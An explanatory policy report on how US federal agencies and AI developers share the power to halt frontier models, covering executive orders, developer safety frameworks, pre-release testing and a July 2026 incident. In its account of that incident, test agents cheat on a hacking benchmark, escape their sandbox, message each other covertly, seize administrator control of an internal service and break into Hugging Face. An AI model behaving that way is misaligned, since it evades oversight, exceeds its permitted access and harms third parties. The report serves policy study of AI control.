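# Who can halt a frontier AI model: the division of roles between US federal agencies and developers

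## What does it take to halt a frontier model, and who can do it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the United States, private companies build and run these models, and several federal agencies oversee parts of the work. A halt is any measure that slows, restricts, suspends or ends the running of a model. A company or a government might want a halt after a loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' intentions and their oversight fails to restrain it. They might also want one if outsiders could use the model for hacking through a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

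In June 2026, the Commerce Department used an export law to take two models from Anthropic, a leading developer, offline because of their hacking abilities. In July, another developer, OpenAI, disclosed that its AI agent had gone rogue during a security test and triggered a hack of the startup Hugging Face. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reported that, days later, two members of the House of Representatives proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a model shut down.

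The people who have access to the computers running a frontier model work for private companies. If federal officials decided that a model had to stop the same night, they could phone the companies, which might well agree. If the companies refused, it is not obvious which agency could force them to comply, or under what law.

### Where a model runs and who controls it

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that make it up. Whoever holds a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model to produce answers or actions, which engineers call inference. A user's request typically passes from an app to an interface that checks the customer's account, then to a server that holds a copy of the weights in the memory of a group of specialized chips. The answer comes back the same way. A popular model runs as many copies at once, in several data centers, so switching off one machine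 would not halt it.

A model is harder to halt when it works as an agent. Ordinary software carries out each action the model proposes, such as running a command or sending a message, and feeds the result back for the next step. That software may run on a customer's computers rather than on the servers that hold the weights. Cutting off inference stops the agent from choosing its next step, but a program it has already launched can keep running until somebody finds and stops it.

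The developer, the company that trains a model and normally controls its weights, can do the most to halt it. It can cancel accounts, change the safeguards, withdraw the model from its own service and stop the copies it runs for internal work. It has less control where a cloud company sells the model through its own platform. The cloud company operates the interface and the servers there, so the developer may have to ask it to act.

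A cloud company in that position is a host, the term for any cloud company or data center operator whose machines run the model. A host can power down servers, cut their network connections or close the developer's account. But hosts do not ordinarily inspect what customers are computing, so a host acting alone might have to cut off everything the developer runs there, including other models, while the same model kept running at another host. Some companies are both developer and host, such as Google, which develops models and owns data centers that run them.

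Deployers are businesses that build a model into their own products or operations. They can do less than a developer but can often act sooner. A bank that uses an agent in its customer service can disconnect it and revoke the passwords it gave the agent without asking anybody, while the model stays available to the developer's other customers.

A federal agency has none of these switches, except for models on its own systems. Nobody in the chain can switch off a copy that an outsider runs on separate machines, whether the developer published the weights or someone stole them.

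### The kinds of halt

"Switching off" a model can mean several things, and they differ a good deal in what they leave running.

| Measure | What stops | What carries on | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an account | One customer's access | Service to everyone else, and to the same person under another name | Developer, or a host that sells the model |
| Throttling | Some of the model's speed, computing power or users | The model itself, slower or for fewer people | Developer; a host, by withdrawing servers |
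| Disabling one ability | One function, such as running code or browsing the web | All other functions | Developer; a deployer, within its own product |
| Suspending service | Customers' access, for a time | Internal use by the developer | Developer, with any host that sells the model |
| Shutdown | All running of the model by those under the order | Copies in anyone else's hands | Developer and every host |
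| Stopping a training run | The making of a new or stronger model | Models already in service, and saved copies of the unfinished one | Developer, or the host of the training run |

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act draw some of the same distinctions. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) treats throttling, suspension and full shutdown as separate abilities that a developer would have to maintain, so that the government could match its response to the severity of the incident. The milder measures are useful because a shutdown also disrupts every hospital, bank and software firm that depends on the model, and an official with no other option may hesitate to use it.

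The difference between suspending service and shutting a model down matters because a model can cause trouble before any customer has access to it. OpenAI's agent went rogue during a test. In October 2026 a State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, wrote that this incident prompted the first action by a new White House task force. Suspending public service would probably not have stopped either model, because the trouble came from the developers' own testing.

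### Five tasks

Halting a model takes five tasks: detecting a problem, judging it, ordering a halt, carrying the halt out, and verifying that the model has stopped. A company that halts its model on its own initiative can do all five in-house, perhaps within an hour. Once the government is involved, the tasks are split among people who know different things.

Companies usually detect problems first, because the developer has the usage logs and deployers notice when an agent misbehaves in their systems. But an intelligence agency or the victim of a hack may learn of a problem before the developer does. It is harder to decide who should judge whether to halt the model. Somebody has to determine whether the danger is real, whether a milder measure would contain it, and whether a halt would do more damage than the model. That takes knowledge of the model, which the developer has, and knowledge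 of threats, some of which is classified. It also takes some independence from the developer's financial interests.

A government agency needs legal authority to order a halt, and without it can only ask for one. Engineers at the developer and at the companies that host the model have to carry it out. Verification is awkward because the people best placed to confirm that every copy has stopped are the people who received the order. An outside check would need access to both the developer's and the hosts' records, and would have to include copies that the developer runs for research.

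After the visa incident, the task force told AI companies to report any rogue behavior by their products and remedy it immediately, according to Gold. This leaves companies to detect and fix the behavior, and officials can assess it themselves only after a company reports it.

### What the federal agencies do

No agency has all five tasks. The main ones have these functions:

- DHS helps protect critical infrastructure such as power grids and pipelines. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues binding security directives to civilian federal agencies and offers guidance and services to states and infrastructure operators.
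- The Commerce Department has two relevant offices. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models that developers agree to share, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of sensitive technology.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", those whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold.
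- The Treasury oversees the financial system and leads a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies coordinate the finding and patching of software flaws.
- In the White House, the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy advise the president and coordinate the agencies, and since October 2026 a task force has dealt with the leading companies directly.

Several of these roles come from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) saw the order as a notable shift for an administration that had championed a nearly hands-off approach, with the NSA and the Treasury moving into central oversight roles. Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA run the work on frontier models and only consult Commerce, through its standards institute.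 Yet Commerce took the Anthropic models offline that same month, because it had a law it could use.

CISA's binding directives apply to the federal government's civilian networks. CISA can tell a federal department to disconnect a product, but those directives do not apply to the product's developer. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organizations should carry out technical work such as benchmarking the models, and with what resources.

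### The first attempt to write the roles down

DHS had tried to settle some of this two years earlier by creating an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. One legal basis for the board was Executive Order 14110 on the safe development and use of AI, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) provided for up to 35 members, with the Secretary of Homeland Security as non-voting chair, and described the board's duties as "solely advisory in nature". The board covered the use of AI in critical infrastructure, a narrower subject than the safety of frontier models in general. More than 20 people joined at the start, including technology and infrastructure executives, civil rights leaders and academics, according to a DHS announcement published by SecurityInfoWatch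 (2024).

On November 14, 2024, DHS and the board published the "Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure". It covered sixteen sectors of the economy (law firm Akin, *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, 2024), and everything in it was voluntary. DHS identified three sources of danger: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or implementation of AI. The framework divided responsibility for preventing them among five groups.

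Cloud providers were to scan their infrastructure for vulnerabilities, keep backup plans for critical services, and agree with customers on clear ways to report suspicious or harmful activity. Developers had the longest list of duties. The law firm Alston & Bird lists a strategy for identifying dangerous capabilities, including those associated with autonomous activity, and tests of whether a system behaves as planned under a wide range of conditions. Morrison Foerster (2025), another law firm, also lists support for independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks. Infrastructure operators were to keep people involved in consequential decisions and be open with the public about their use of AI. Civil society, such as universities, nonprofits and labor unions, would work with developers on standards and help inform policymakers and the public. Government agencies were to use AI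 responsibly, avoid discriminatory outcomes, and fund good practice.

Of the five tasks, these duties mostly cover detection, with some judging in advance. The reporting channels between hosts and their customers would still be useful today. But neither law firm's summary lists a duty to be able to switch a model off, or gives anyone the job of ordering it. In both, the government's role is to use AI carefully and provide funds. This is perhaps unsurprising in a document about keeping power grids and hospitals running, where the usual worry is that a system will stop.

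The board lost its members on January 20, 2025, when the acting Secretary of Homeland Security ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. Trump revoked Biden's order the same day. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* records the stated reason, a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". A letter of protest published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) accepted that every president has a right to choose advisers, but called the immediate removal of the existing members, with no replacements ready, "brash and shortsighted".

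DHS then abolished the board itself, effective March 7, 2025, in its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). The same notice closed the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a forum where the department met with infrastructure companies. The notice does not mention the framework, which was voluntary and so needed no repeal. In January 2025, Morrison Foerster thought the framework's recommendations might become industry standard with or without the new administration's help. Trump's 2026 order assigns related work to some of the same agencies without referring to the framework.

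### The position in December 2026

The most active federal body is now the White House task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. Trump announced it on October 4, 2026, with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as its head and Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). At a meeting on October 15, the task force adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force's leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will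 not be tolerated". They did not discuss any new laws or rules at that meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

So far, the task force has obtained only voluntary pledges. In early December, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, all by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Auditors might eventually help with verification. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest hosts, are not among the six.

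Voluntary arrangements can constrain developers in practice, because a company that wants the government's goodwill may stop a model on request. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before an advanced model's release would in effect formalize what the administration already does, even though Trump's June order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing.

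No federal statute written for the purpose gives any agency the power to halt a frontier model. According to Lieu's office, developers were not required in July to keep a working ability to intervene when a model behaves dangerously. Several bills would give an agency the power to block or halt a model, but Congress has passed none of them. The AI Kill Switch Act would give that power to DHS, while the three main proposals that Hashim and colleagues compared in December would give it to Commerce. If a developer refused a request to halt a model now, officials would have to find a law that Congress wrote for something else, as Commerce did in June.

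## What do developers do on their own?

For now, the decision to stop a frontier model normally falls to its developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that names the abilities the company considers dangerous and explains what it will do when a model has them. These frameworks began as voluntary promises and later became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how it complies with such laws, but kept its own framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

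### What the frameworks promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for a model's abilities, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Development halts only if those safeguards are not ready. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

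Competition can loosen these rules. Fortune (2025) reported that under OpenAI's April 2025 revision of the framework, the company would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk.

On September 1, 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, its highest level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by strengthening Astra's safeguards and preparing it for release, so in practice even a model at the highest level could go ahead under certain conditions.

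Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), at version 3.1 since April, also uses capability levels that call for extra protection. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, Google DeepMind cannot broadly deploy a model until a designated internal body has approved a safety case, a documented argument that the risks are acceptable. That check comes before wide release, which is late if problems start in testing. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review, found the framework's governance section thin and its outside accountability limited.

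Anthropic used to have the clearest commitment to stop. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer quotes the original requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The commitment did not depend on other companies doing the same.

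Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped its earlier rule. Semafor described the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses. One Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for risk reports, external review and a safety roadmap. It separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans, and an appendix covers its commitments related to competitors. Anthropic (2026) said the revision would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

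The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises are worth much. The competitive argument is serious, because a company that stops alone falls behind while the danger it feared may still arrive from a rival. But it also means that a developer is least likely to stop in a close race, when a halt might matter most. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

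### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident shows how a developer handled a real decision to stop. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products. It ran them in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

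The agents looked for a way to cheat on the test. They escaped the sandbox, guessed that Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share models and code, might hold the answers, and broke into its production systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face later counted more than 17,600 hacking actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*.

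OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem. According to its technical report on the incident, agents in training runs began leaving messages for each other on an internal software service in May. Around May 26, an internal team saw some of this activity, along with cases of agents accessing the internet when they were not allowed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

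A week later the agents' activity overwhelmed the internal service and caused an outage. On July 5, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with new restrictions. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or grasp its significance. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

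Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in. Its monitoring system, which uses AI to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion, and its staff closed the flaws, removed the intruder and rebuilt the affected machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack by an autonomous agent system, but the company could not name the model behind it. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement. It had also tried to analyze the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead used a model with published weights on its own machines.

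OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on July 19. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on July 20 the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped the tests, informed Hugging Face and told the public the next day. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the July 19 alert, but Hugging Face had already contained and announced the attack by then.

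OpenAI stopped the test quickly but took longer to stop the models, even though it had full control of its own machines and no customers were using the models. Its staff reported by July 23 that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, and they locked away its weights. On July 25 the company ended all training and inference for the research model and models derived from it. On July 29 it shut down another, lightly used version from the same family that staff had since found.

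The government mostly watched the OpenAI incident. The FBI declined to comment (Combs, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, 2026). A White House official quoted in Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) said that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, spoke with OpenAI employees and argued that the incident showed why government agencies should test models. Lawmakers proposed the AI Kill Switch Act the same week.

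A federal order would probably have added little at that point, since OpenAI had already stopped the tests. An order would have been useful in June or early July, but nobody outside the company had reason to ask for one then. Between July 16 and July 20, the public knew about the attack but not which model was behind it, so an agency that could order a halt would probably not have known which developer to contact.

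### New rules for stopping

Fortune (2026) reported in late July that OpenAI was under significant pressure from security researchers and executives to publish its side of the story. OpenAI acknowledged in the technical report that followed that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. According to the report, OpenAI now uses automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning and their actions during training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If responders cannot conclusively rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

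OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But the June 27 alert reached the right people, and they let the test continue. In June, tests apparently continued unless staff had a reason to stop them. Staff now need a reason to continue, and this new default may be a more important change than the monitoring.

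In November, OpenAI published a fuller account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*. For research work, OpenAI has a mechanism that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a summary on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically.

OpenAI also voluntarily slowed its own development. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the incident and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability as signs of growing risk. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company paused about two weeks of training aimed at deployment and kept its largest planned training run on hold, along with much of its hacking research.

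### Outside assessors

Most outside testing used to happen shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, pointed out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing would not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo added that some of the most severe risks may come from a company's internal use of a model, and that these risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. It proposes putting evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees.

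Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving employee-like access. METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto them.

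The first results show that, even with that right to publish, readers have to take a good deal on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly how much it matters, but they can't see it. METR and Anthropic's researchers were also quite uncertain about how to interpret the evidence, much of which had several plausible readings.

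OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own training or the controls on them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce will spend only six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the pilot falls short of the employee-level access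 Altman had promised.

None of these assessors can stop a model. They can examine it, question staff and publish what they find, but the company decides what to do. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to the industry, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have a regulator's legal powers behind them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

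Still, assessors can make it harder for a company to overlook a warning. If an outsider with a right to publish had been in the room on June 27, the on-call staff might have thought harder about letting the test continue.

### Should the decision stay with developers?

The best argument for leaving the decision to halt a model to developers is that they are the ones who can carry it out. On July 20, OpenAI's staff knew which tests to stop, which accounts to remove and which machines to rebuild, and they did much of it within hours. Developers are also better placed to judge the danger. If METR and Anthropic's own researchers struggle to interpret the evidence with inside access, an agency without it would probably do worse. OpenAI's pauses after the incident show that a company will sometimes stop costly work without being ordered to.

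The weak points are detection and judgment. The people who knew most about the test received a warning in June and let it continue, then restarted similar tests in July after finding that agents had seized control of an internal service. They may well have honestly misread something nobody had seen before. But a company has reasons to finish its tests and release its models, and someone without those reasons might have been more cautious. The frameworks also show commercial pressure, as Anthropic gave up its pause pledge partly because of competitors and OpenAI left itself room to follow a rival's release.

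Models that only the developer uses are the hardest case, because there are no customers to complain and fewer outsiders to notice a problem. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. According to the article, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones that have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

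OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. The July incident at Hugging Face supports the point about internal models, since the model that did most of the damage was never meant for release.

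## What does the government see before release?

Federal officials can examine many frontier models before release through two schemes that developers join voluntarily. The older one is a set of testing agreements with CAISI, part of the Commerce Department. The newer one comes from Executive Order 14409, and under it the NSA decides which models need the closest look.

### CAISI's testing agreements

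MeriTalk reported that CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The agreements gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service noted that they provided no public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed national security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Meta still had no agreement in late June, when the White House was pressing it to submit its models (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

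The tests cover abilities that matter for national security. Developers often hand over versions with weakened or removed safeguards so that testers can see what the model can do without them. Experts from other agencies can take part, in classified settings if necessary. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements also allow testing after release.

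The findings go to the government and the developer. NIST describes the intended result as "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that receives a bad report decides for itself how to respond. CAISI used to publish some of its assessments, but days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told it to stop (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

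In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the center might alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could give the small center more influence. Outsiders can no longer check what the center finds or whether a developer acts on it.

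CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page, the name changed after a September 29 order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. The center remains the industry's main point of contact for testing.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

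The June order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. Officials argued for weeks over how strict the order should be, and a Hoover Institution paper describes the result as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had withdrawn. Section 3, which covers frontier models, gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up a review process.

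The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmark for testing a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold for covered frontier models. Only hacking ability counts toward the threshold, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, or that tended to escape its operators' control, would not qualify on those grounds.

The Director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. A developer can ask for this decision while it is still working on the model.

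Under the order's text, the developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe this period as the month before public release, but the public may have to wait longer because those partners get the model first. While officials have access, rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property apply.

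The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which are organizations that get a model early so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, particularly in critical infrastructure. The order contains no criteria for choosing them. A separate section gives CISA the job of helping organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

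Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits what officials can do under section 3, but section 5 expressly preserves their powers under other laws. Section 5 also rules out using the order as the basis for a lawsuit against the government, so a company that felt forced into a licensing system could not rely on section 3(c) to sue.

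| Task | Who leads or decides | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the benchmark and designing the voluntary framework | Treasury; the Defense Department, through the NSA; DHS, through CISA | The White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science and technology adviser; Commerce, through NIST |
| Deciding which models are covered | The Director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director; the science and technology adviser; the Director of CISA; other Defense Department officials |
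| Choosing trusted partners | Developers and the government together | Nobody named |
| Helping infrastructure operators get cybersecurity tools | DHS, through CISA | The White House budget office; the national security adviser; the National Cyber Director |

CISA helps lead the design of the process but only advises on individual models. Commerce advises on the design and has no named role in deciding which models are covered, even though CAISI, which is part of Commerce, had already carried out more than 40 evaluations.

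The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out, the definition of a covered model is narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target for hackers.

### How OpenAI came to limit GPT-5.6

The government tried this kind of review before the framework existed. OpenAI showed officials its next model, GPT-5.6, over about a month, starting before Anthropic took two models offline under a Commerce Department order on June 12. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to restrict the launch to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time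 the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

On June 24, Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Although the order gives Commerce and the two White House offices only advisory roles, they seem to have handled much of the negotiation.

A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gave a milder assessment of Sol, the strongest version. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the Critical level in its safety framework. OpenAI also said it was phasing the release partly because benchmarks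 cannot capture every way people might use a model.

OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6 on June 26. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government had approved the companies' participation, while OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their names with the government. OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected officials to approve each customer.

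OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. The defenders matter most to the security case, since without access they cannot use the model to find flaws before attackers do. The trusted partner scheme helps only the defenders on its list. OpenAI said it complied because it saw this as the best route to a broad release within weeks and wanted to help officials develop a repeatable process.

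The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on July 8. The break-in at Hugging Face began three days later. Officials reviewing GPT-5.6 before its launch could have learned little about the unreleased research model that did most of the damage.

### The unpublished framework

On August 3, a White House official said the administration had completed the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. The official argued that the government did not have to publish a document just because it was unclassified.

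More than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, reviewed the framework at the White House the next day (高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). Officials did not let them scan or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that the companies were essentially working from memory.

Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings. On August 4, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition, and one source told Axios that the government's definition amounted to "you know what I mean".

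During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several parts of the government take part, and no single office runs the review. The officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they plan to release. That makes the results more relevant to customers, but officials may see little of a model during development.

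The framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download, and explicitly does not restrict them once they are public. This exempts the strongest Chinese open models. A source told Axios that the scheme depends on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

Which companies have joined is less clear. In August the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, and attending a meeting did not commit a company to anything. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Officials told the invited companies they planned a public event to promote the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable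 federal rules, objected to the secrecy in a post quoted by Fortune (2026): "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work".

In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework's publication (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, listed what remained unclear, including whether the framework stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments.

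The main change since August has been a separate pledge, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the end of September after a meeting with Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centered on independent audits and internal controls. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to ABC News. The pledge may improve safety inside the companies without giving officials any more access before a release.

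### Is it licensing in practice?

Critics from different political camps think the voluntary scheme is in effect a licensing system. Adam Conner makes the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was devising a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing" regime and argued that the events of June had proved it.

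Conner's first premise is that in a licensing system, the government sets the standards a product must meet, decides who can have it early, and decides when the company can release it. The second is that the administration now does all three. It has an unpublished framework for reviewing models, it approved the first users of GPT-5.6, and it cleared the model for general release.

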